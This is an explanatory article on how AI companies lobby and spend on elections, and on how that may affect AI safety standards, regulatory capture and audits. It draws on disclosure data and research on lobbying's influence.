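# AI developers' lobbying and the independence of AI safety standards

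## What are lobbying, capture and safety standards, and how are they connected?

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build artificial intelligence models. Governments in Europe, the United States and elsewhere have begun to write rules on how these companies should test and control their models. The companies lobby legislators and officials over these rules. They also supply much of the technical evidence that officials use, because few outsiders know the models as well as they do. Their engineers help draft technical standards, which are documents that turn a legal duty such as "manage the system's risks" into detailed steps that a firm can follow and an auditor can check.

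Lobbying is not improper in itself. Legislators who wrote rules for AI without talking to anyone who builds it would probably write bad ones. But the people who know most about AI also stand to gain from lenient rules, or from strict ones that their rivals cannot afford to meet.

### Lobbying, election spending and public comments

Lobbying means trying to influence a law, rule or official decision by contacting the people who make it. Legal definitions are narrower, and they determine what appears in public records. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (U.S. Congress, 1995) defines a lobbying contact as a spoken or written communication, on a client's behalf, to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior executive official about legislation, regulations, government programmes or nominations. Research and planning also count as lobbying if they are intended for use in such contacts.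 The Act lists nineteen exceptions, including testimony to a congressional committee, service on a federal advisory committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and comments filed in a public proceeding. An employee who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months is not a "lobbyist" under the Act, so a chief executive can meet several senators without counting as one.

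The most important exception here is for formal public comments. When a US agency proposes a regulation, it publishes a notice and invites anyone to respond in writing. The responses are public, so opponents can read and answer them, which they cannot do with a private meeting. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which governs the register of lobbyists in Brussels, counts contributions to consultations as interest representation, along with meetings, campaigns and commissioned research. Like the US definition, it excludes answers to direct requests for facts or expertise. American and European lobbying totals therefore measure different things. The US definition also excludes most work on private standards committees, because their members are not usually officials, and the European list of examples does not mention such committees.

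Election spending differs from lobbying in that it aims to change who holds office rather than persuade the people who already do. In the United States, large sums are spent mainly through super PACs. These political committees emerged after the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* recounts. According to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Registering as a Super PAC*, they may take unlimited contributions from people, companies and unions. They may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate their advertising with them. Election spending and lobbying can reinforce each other, since a legislator who has watched a super PAC help defeat a colleague may listen differently to the lobbyist of the company that funded it.

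### Regulatory capture

Lobbying often fails, and it sometimes improves a law. One bad result it can have is regulatory capture. The idea took its modern form in 1971, when the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have identified it with the idea ever since.

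Stigler argued that an industry with political power can benefit more from rules than from money. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the firms already in the market. He therefore expected every industry with enough power to seek control over entry.

One of the article's examples is the limits that all American states placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. These could protect roads, which heavy trucks damage, but they could also protect railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits for four-wheeled trucks where railways ran longer hauls and faced less of a threat from road transport, where farmers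 owned more trucks, and where the roads were better. Concern for the roads would explain the last result even without railway influence, so the figures suggest mixed motives.

Later scholars thought that Stigler and his followers were too quick to conclude that regulation had been captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, a single concession is not enough, and neither is a rule that happens to suit the industry, because good rules sometimes do. They call capture weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rule or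 replacing it entirely. They add that other interests, such as unions or activists, can also capture regulation. A campaign group that wants AI rules stricter than the public interest justifies could therefore be accused of capture, as could a developer that wants them looser.

The weak point in the definition is "the public interest", which nobody can observe directly. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the aims in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for judging an agency that has departed from its instructions, but badly for lobbying that took place before the statute passed. A large part of AI lobbying is of this kind, because many of the main AI statutes are new or still in draft.

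Stigler described a kind of capture that produces rules that burden newcomers. Carpenter and Moss describe an opposite kind, corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, narrowed or left unenforced. They suspect that corrosive capture is easier to organise, because lower costs benefit every firm in an industry while entry barriers benefit only some.

AI developers may lobby for stricter rules or for lighter ones. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn that developers of large general-purpose AI models may lobby for rules, including safety standards, that raise the cost of entering the market. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. A $5 million testing programme would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20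 million. Vipra and Korinek also report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to put obligations on businesses that build products on top of general-purpose models rather than on the models' developers, which would mean lighter rules for the developers.

A rule can burden small firms more than large ones and still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about Stigler's theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). US law requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Someone who objects to an AI safety rule because it favours large developers has identified a real drawback, but still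 has to weigh it against the harm the rule prevents.

### Information capture

A company can also dominate a decision without changing anyone's loyalties. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when US agencies write regulations. Agencies must by law consider everything participants submit, and there is almost no limit on how much they can submit. Well-funded participants send long technical comments, follow-up memoranda and petitions for reconsideration, all of which agency staff have to work through. Public-interest groups with small budgets cannot keep up with the growing record, so they drop out even if no one has persuaded them, and the agency hears mostly from one side. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a regulator's decisions gained through the volume or complexity of the information a party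 supplies.

Unlike capture in the older sense, information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure, or when nobody is trying to manipulate anything. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not count some cases that Wagner would call information capture. If the problem is the volume of paper and the imbalance of resources, stricter ethics rules for officials will not do much to fix it.

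Wagner's evidence comes from pollution and toxic-chemical rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency, so applying it to AI takes some inference, but the conditions look similar. Wagner argues that information capture thrives where technical questions dominate and the people a rule protects are numerous and scattered. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies struggle to hire AI specialists, and that even a well-staffed agency cannot easily learn how companies adjust and use their systems in practice. Officials then turn to the companies, which may offer their own internal practices as the model for everyone. This argument supports Dickinson's opposition to most new technology-specific laws, but someone who wants strict AI laws could agree about the problem and ask for better-staffed agencies.

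### Five kinds of rule

The word "rules" covers documents with very different authors and very different legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators, often from a draft by the government (in the EU, by the European Commission) | From the date it applies, on everyone it covers |
| Agency regulation | A government agency, under powers that a statute gives it | Once final, on everyone it covers, unless a court strikes it down |
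| Technical standard | A committee of experts, under a standards organisation | Voluntary by default; binding if a law or contract requires it |
| Code of practice | A regulator, an industry group or experts whom an authority appoints | On those who sign it, to the extent that the code or a statute provides |
| Safety framework | The developer itself | By the developer's own promise, unless a statute obliges it to keep that promise |

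A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. The developer writes it and can usually change it. A standard or a code can become more binding than it first appears when a statute gives developers a legal advantage for following it, which is how the European Union regulates AI.

### From a statute to an audit

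The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for ranking job applicants as high-risk in most cases. When it does, the company selling the software must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

While a law is being drafted, a firm can lobby over which products count as high-risk, who has the legal duty, and words like "acceptable". Dickinson gives the example of California, whose legislature rushed through a consumer privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot proposal. Legislators relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the law had vague definitions and useful exceptions. Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith and accepts that the law gave people meaningful new rights.

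After the statute passes, the European Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to spell out the duty in technical terms, and a committee that includes company employees drafts the standard. Suppose one draft requires the company to keep a register of risks, name a person responsible for each and review the list every year. Another requires it to test the software on a set number of applications, and sets a maximum gap between the selection rates for men and women. Both are ways of managing risk, but the company could keep the register without changing its product, while it might have to rebuild the product to pass the test. An engineer on the committee can have a legitimate reason to argue for the register, such as that nobody yet knows the right threshold, and the employer benefits whether or not the engineer intended this.

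The choice carries legal weight because of a rule called presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but it must then build its own case and risk losing. Most companies will probably follow the standard, so for them the committee's text determines what "manage the risks" means, although no legislator voted on it.

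In the United States, an agency regulation often follows a statute, and a company can try to influence the regulation through the comment process that Wagner describes.

The last step is to check whether the system complies with the standard. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including hiring software, the company assesses its own compliance. Some other products, including certain biometric systems, may need an outside assessor. In both cases, the assessor compares the standard with records that the company produced. The company also decided which tests to run, on what data, and where the "system" under assessment begins and ends. If it hires an outside auditor, it normally chooses and pays that auditor. An honest audit can therefore confirm that the risk register is complete without showing whether the software treats applicants fairly.

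*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving private checkers a larger role. Governments would license several private bodies to certify developers of the most advanced models. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition among the certifiers is meant to encourage better methods of oversight. It could also lead certifiers to lower their standards to attract developers, and the proposal includes safeguards against this.

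### Conflict of interest

The engineer on the committee and the auditor the company pays both have a conflict of interest. A professional judgement should serve a primary interest, such as the accuracy of a safety test or the protection of the people a standard covers. A secondary interest is anything else the person making the judgement stands to gain, such as a salary, shares, a research grant or the success of a cause. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will sway the judgement.

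The definition refers to circumstances, such as who pays an auditor, because outsiders can see them. Outsiders cannot see why the auditor passed a particular test, and often the auditor could not say for certain either. Reporting that someone has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse them of misconduct, or even of error. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that the judge would have ruled unfairly.

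The Brookings Institution, for example, had a conflict of interest when it published the study by Vipra and Korinek, but the study shows no obvious sign of bias towards Brookings' donors. Brookings discloses on the opening page that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all give it money. It also states there that donations did not influence the findings, which readers cannot check. The study concludes that governments may need to regulate the makers of the most advanced models much as they regulate public utilities, a recommendation those donors would be unlikely to pay for.

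## How much do AI developers spend on influence, and what access do they get?

American law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. Meta, Amazon and Google, which have lobbied on many subjects for years, still spend the most. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI and spend far less, but their spending is growing much faster.

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and the AI chipmaker Nvidia $4.9 million. All organisations reported a total of $5.33 billion in federal lobbying that year, according to *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* from LegiList, a site that compiles the official filings.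 The five companies accounted for about 1.3% of that total.

Anthropic reported spending $100,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024. Its reported spending rose to $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.01 million in the third, according to LegiList. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Anthropic was spending $1.6 million a quarter and OpenAI $1 million.

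The table below gives six companies' totals in millions of dollars. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from LegiList, and the other companies' 2025 totals come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

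| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | +3% |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.57 | −1% |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.69 | +35% |
| Anthropic | 1.01 | 1.97 | +95% |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | −34% |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.2 | +30% |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia's spending has been less steady. Its 2025 total was seven times its 2024 total, but by the spring of 2026 it was spending less than Anthropic. Spending is a poor guide to success. In July 2025, Axios (2025) observed that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington while spending less than other technology giants.

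Much of this money has little to do with AI safety. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta lobbied on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, according to Axios, and OpenAI lobbied on subjects including copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity. Anthropic's record spending in the first quarter coincided with a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings, so the company was lobbying partly as a government supplier. Each company reports a single total for all its lobbying, so outsiders can't tell how much it spent on each subject.

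Totals for AI lobbying are hard to interpret because not all of the clients build AI. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Lobbying firms earned 38% more from such work in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members worry about models trained on their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount Bloomberg Government compared with Nvidia's spending. A society of composers and music publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

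The number of lobbyists has grown too. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, and most of them represented corporate interests, according to a study by the consumer group Public Citizen described in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported, using a count from the campaign group Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put the number at 324 for the second quarter, including 31 who worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Four years earlier, Issue One adds, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists.

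### Why two counts of the same filings disagree

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The 23% rise implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the three companies' second-quarter figures in the table, which match Issue One's for each company, add up to only $4.42 million, leaving about $1.7 million unaccounted for.

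There is a similar gap in the comparison with 2025, where POGO's 61% rise implies about $4.66 million for the third quarter but the table lists $3.83 million. An arithmetic error in one quarter would not explain both gaps. POGO first published the rises as 22% and nearly 60%, but that revision barely changes the gaps.

The most likely explanation is that POGO counted some money twice. When a company hires a lobbying firm, both file a report. The firm reports the fee as income, and the company is supposed to include the same fee in its own total, along with the cost of its in-house staff. Adding the two reports counts the fee twice. LegiList avoids this by using either the company's own total or the sum of its firms' fees, whichever is larger, for each organisation and year. If it added them instead, its national total for 2025 would be $6.16 billion rather than $5.33 billion.

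The known fees are roughly the size of the gaps. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid outside lobbyists $490,000 and OpenAI paid $330,000, according to an article republished by the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting. If Nvidia's outside lobbyists cost about $1 million a year, as Bloomberg Government's comparison with the recording industry suggests, that adds perhaps $250,000 a quarter. The total of about $1.1 million would cover two-thirds of the second-quarter gap and slightly more than all of the 2025 gap. Fees may well have risen in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI both set spending records.

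Other explanations fit less well. Companies sometimes correct a report by filing an amended version, as Anthropic did for the second quarter of 2025, when it changed $910,000 to $920,000. Adding both versions would overstate its spending that quarter by $910,000. But the smallest of the three reports for the third quarter of 2025 was OpenAI's, at $920,000, so counting even one report twice would add more than that quarter's gap. OpenAI's nonprofit arm has also filed separately from its business, but it reported only $150,000 for the second quarter of 2025.

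POGO has therefore probably counted some spending twice, though this is not proven. Double counting would inflate its totals more than their growth, because it would affect every quarter. If the 23% rise is about right, the companies' own third-quarter reports should add up to around $5.4 million. POGO's estimate that the three have spent $37 million since the start of 2024 may be too high for the same reason.

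Figures for Alphabet's lobbying spending vary by source. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet. Issue One's count of Alphabet's lobbyists also rose from 88 to 111 in three months. Issue One may have included fees or subsidiaries that Axios left out. Alphabet's 2025 total averages about $3.3 million a quarter, much closer to the Axios figure. Comparisons of a company's spending over time are more reliable when all the figures come from one source.

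### What companies do not have to disclose

A US lobbying report lists the client, the lobbyists, the subjects and often the bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. It also lists any senior government posts the lobbyists used to hold. The company does not have to disclose which side it took, which officials its lobbyists met, or what it asked them for. Two developers that lobby on the same AI safety bill can therefore file similar reports even if one is trying to pass it and the other to block it.

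The sums in federal lobbying reports are not strictly comparable, because the law lets a company choose to report the amount it calculated for tax purposes, and the tax code defines lobbying differently. The reports also leave out most lobbying of state governments, which have passed many of the AI laws that developers object to.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, the Substack writer cainhillier tried to use these reports to learn who was lobbying on AI and about what. The writer concluded that the large technology companies dominated the flow of information to congressional staff, and that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several industry groups also lobbied steadily on export controls, copyright and safety. The reports supported few other firm conclusions. Counting filings can show who talks to Congress most, which helps in judging the risk of information capture, but not what they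 said.

Organisations in the European Union's Transparency Register state their yearly lobbying costs within a range, the EU proposals they are trying to influence and the associations they belong to, so it is easier to connect a developer to its trade groups than it is in the US. But the ranges hide small changes, the figures come out once a year rather than every quarter, and, as in the US, organisations do not have to say what they wanted changed.

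Trade associations are a larger gap in both systems. A company that doesn't want to oppose a popular bill under its own name can have an association do it, and the association reports how much it spent but not which member pressed for the lobbying. The American technology associations TechNet and NetChoice spent $440,000 and $60,000, respectively, on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One.

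Nvidia's campaign to keep selling chips to China shows how hard it is to trace lobbying money. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Teter helped direct the association's lobbying as part of an effort worth nearly $10.5 million. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (2026), the technology journalist Dana Pritchard tried to trace that total. Nvidia's own reports for 2025 came to $4.97 million, and Pritchard could not find the source of another $3.7 million. The CBS figure may still be right, since its reporters also had sources with inside knowledge, but an outsider cannot confirm it from the public record.

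Gifts to think tanks usually appear in neither register. Brookings chose to name the technology companies that fund it, but US lobbying law generally does not require those companies to report such donations. A legislator may read a think tank's paper without learning who paid for it.

### Money for elections

AI companies and investors have put far more into the 2026 elections than into lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and a small number of executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors it names include OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The count dates from 29 September, so it misses the last five weeks of the campaign. It may also be too low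 for the earlier months, because some of the groups spend on elections without disclosing their donors (known as "dark money").

The largest of the new super PACs is Leading the Future, which started with $100 million from Brockman and other AI investors (Issue One, 2025). It supports candidates who favour light regulation and a single national policy instead of differing state laws. Meta promised "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Issue One and Campaign Legal Center trace the strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections to resist strict regulation.

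Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a political group that backs candidates who want more oversight of AI, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. If Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total includes both donations, they make up more than a fifth of it, so the total is not a measure of opposition to regulation.

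Anthropic has donated to the pro-regulation side, but the other side has more money. Leading the Future's starting fund alone was two and a half times as large as Anthropic's gifts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

A company that asks for stricter rules has interests of its own. Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors, according to Earle, and the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis said: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and the suspicion is reasonable. But showing that the purpose or main effect of the rules Anthropic supports is to hinder rivals would require evidence about those rules, such as whether they exempt small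 developers. The donations alone are consistent with either concern for safety or a wish to limit competition. Leading the Future's donors may likewise sincerely believe that strict rules would hold back a useful technology and also expect to profit from looser ones.

The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran against another state legislator, Micah Lasher. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that backed Bores, part of about $10 million from groups connected with Anthropic, while Leading the Future attacked him. Lasher won. Opponents of strict state AI laws could advertise the result as a victory, though primary voters had plenty of reasons besides AI for their choice.

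In most races the groups spent much less. By September Public First Action had spent only around $100,000 on an advertisement for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who supports government oversight of AI, and it still had most of its money. Unspent money may still influence legislators, who know that either side could use it against them in the next election.

### Meetings, appointments and hiring

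Some forms of access cost a company very little. In 2026 the White House appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to its advisory council on AI. According to Issue One, he joined Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, Oracle's executive chairman Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen as advisers to the administration. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts service on a federal advisory committee, so an executive can regularly discuss AI policy with the government there without adding to the company's reported lobbying spending.

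Andreessen combines several routes to influence. He invests in AI companies, advises the White House on AI and donates to the super PACs' election campaigns. The firm he co-founded also spent $790,000 lobbying Congress in the second quarter of 2025. Lobbying reports cover only the last of these activities. All of them are legal, and a government that wants advice on AI has good reasons to ask people who know the industry. But Andreessen has a clear conflict of interest, because his advice could affect the value of his investments.

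Issue One also argues that access has won the companies protection. It says the White House intervened so that Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. It also says Meta tried behind the scenes to insert legal immunity for the industry into a child-safety bill. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, and these serious allegations need stronger evidence than its spending figures do, because anyone can check the figures against the filings. An administration that already favoured the companies might have protected them without any lobbying.

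Private conversations are harder still to trace. CBS News, citing unnamed sources, reported that Teter spoke with government officials several times a day during Nvidia's campaign on chip exports. It said one of them was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department controls such exports. Few campaign groups could expect that kind of contact. Lobbying reports do not include a log of calls, so the public knows about these conversations because people talked to reporters.

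EU institutions publish more about meetings. Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with European Parliament and European Commission officials than any single European company did, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026). American technology companies also spent more. Kitson takes this as a sign that they have more influence than European firms, but a count of meetings measures access, not influence. An official may meet a company often because its products raise many problems. The three companies also have business before the EU on competition, app stores and data protection, so an unknown share of the meetings concerned AI.

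AI developers can gain access by hiring people who already know the officials. Many of the lobbyists now working on AI learned technology policy in earlier government jobs, according to Bloomberg Government. Lobbyist Mike Hettinger's firm gets more than 30% of its federal revenue from work tied to AI, and he said that merely mentioning AI gets the attention of many people in Congress. Former officials can explain to a developer how an agency reaches decisions, and explain the technology to former colleagues who may have nobody else to ask.

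OpenAI has hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, as a lobbyist. Yauch-Lewis (2026), in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer’s Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us*, sees the appointment as an example of how closely powerful families in both parties are tied to large companies. The article appeared on the site of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. The hire creates a conflict of interest that voters can reasonably want to know about, though it does not show that the senator has done anything for OpenAI. Anthropic also has political connections through its board member Reed Hastings, the Netflix founder. According to Earle, Hastings and his wife, Patty Quillen, have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years.

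## Does lobbying change policy, and how would one know?

Researchers have good evidence that political donors get better meetings with officials, and that clients pay more for lobbyists with powerful friends. They have much weaker evidence that money changes laws. Many lobbying campaigns fail, and when a company gets the law it wanted, nobody can observe what would have passed if it had not lobbied.

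### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who are already allies, although undecided or opposed legislators might seem more obvious targets. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by comparing lobbying to a matching grant, which adds to what the recipient already spends on some purpose. Lobbyists give selected legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour.

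Suppose a senator who already favours light regulation of AI has one aide who can work on the issue one day a week. If a developer's lobbyists supply a legal analysis, draft amendments and a list of undecided colleagues, the senator can contest a dozen clauses instead of two. The bill may come out weaker even though the developer has not bought a vote or changed anyone's mind. A study that looked only for changed votes would find no effect. A senator who wants stricter rules could get the same help from a campaign group with enough staff.

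Legislators sometimes seek this help out. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which a policymaker and a lobby, both with limited resources, can each gather information or pay for policymaking. In some circumstances, the policymaker deliberately gets the lobby to do so. A legislature that underfunds its own technical staff may therefore be partly responsible for its dependence on companies.

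*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with AI policy experts, reports that technology companies have also helped to pay for technical staff in Congress. A former congressional staffer interviewed for the study said that extra technical expertise makes an office somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Technical staff may spot unworkable rules, or they may share the outlook of the companies that fund them, and the resulting bill could look the same either way.

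### Access through donations

*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* explains that access to an official is useful mainly as a chance to influence how a bill is drafted and how a committee amends it. Donors clearly meet legislators often, but it is hard to tell whether their donations lead to the meetings, because donors tend to give to legislators who share their views and might have met them anyway.

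Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, got around this problem with a field experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by emailing the offices of 191 U.S. representatives, all from one party. The emails requested meetings with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the CREDO members as "local campaign donors", while emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same, and CREDO's staff followed a script in all later correspondence.

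The donor label made little difference to whether an office offered a meeting. 48% did so for donors and 43% for constituents, a gap that could easily be chance. The label made a large difference to who attended. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in 12.5% of the offices that expected donors, but in only 2.4% of those that expected constituents. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. If the label had no effect, differences in attendance this large would arise less than once in a hundred such experiments. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the 12.5% represents only eight offices and the 2.4% only three.

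The emails did not say that anyone had given money to the legislator in question, so Kalla and Broockman think a donor who hands over a large cheque in person is unlikely to get a smaller advantage. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested a grassroots group, not a company. They also could not tell why the donor label worked. An office might hope for a donation, or it might assume that donors know or care more about the issue.

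They also could not tell whether the meetings changed anything. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the experiment, the same proportion of each group, and several of them had never answered CREDO's emails. The House did not vote on the bill.

Donors do not seem to have an advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment with freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. The law requires officials to respond to such requests, whereas a chief of staff can decline a meeting for any reason, so donations may matter most where officials can choose whom to help.

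### Personal connections

Lobbyists with federal government experience brought in about 56% of American lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients might hire them for their contacts, or because they are capable and understand how Congress works.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated these explanations by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office. A lobbyist who used to work for the senator keeps their skills and knowledge but loses a connection to someone in power. Using congressional employment records and a decade of lobbying reports, the economists compared these lobbyists with other former staffers from the same party and chamber whose old bosses had stayed in office.

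Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that revenue for lobbyists who had worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The typical former staffer lost about $182,000 a year. This figure counts the full value of the contracts that named the lobbyist, so not all of it was personal income. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, fell within six months of the senator's departure, and was still about 20% lower three years later. The fall was larger when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee (36%) or the Appropriations Committee (31%), and there was no clear effect when the senator had sat on neither.

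Clients were therefore paying for a link to a powerful person as well as for expertise. The study has no direct evidence on whether they got better laws. Companies probably wouldn't keep paying for something useless, but the benefit might be early news of a committee's plans, or a chance to explain their position to someone who then ignores it. Connections can also make it easier to give the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe, because a busy legislator is more likely to use draft amendments from someone they trust.

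A sequence of events can prove little about lobbying's influence. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft is one of the largest companies in the industry and might have had two seats anyway.

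### Setting the agenda and controlling information

A company can influence a law before anyone drafts it by affecting which problems officials worry about and which solutions they consider. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. According to Wei and colleagues, companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. They also publish their own safety practices, which officials may adopt as a starting point, and encourage governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. Some of this may be good advice, but it narrows the options that legislators later debate.

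Companies can also steer a debate towards technical details. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. Groups with a stake in the policy but no engineers then find it hard to take part.

Wagner describes officials who have more material than they can read, but AI developers can also gain by disclosing too little. Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited OpenAI, which published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They also said companies select examples of responsible behaviour to make regulation look less necessary.

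In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, research organisations and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the number of interviews, out of 17, in which experts identified each channel as important.

| Channel of influence | Interviews |
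|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing official procedures | 1 |

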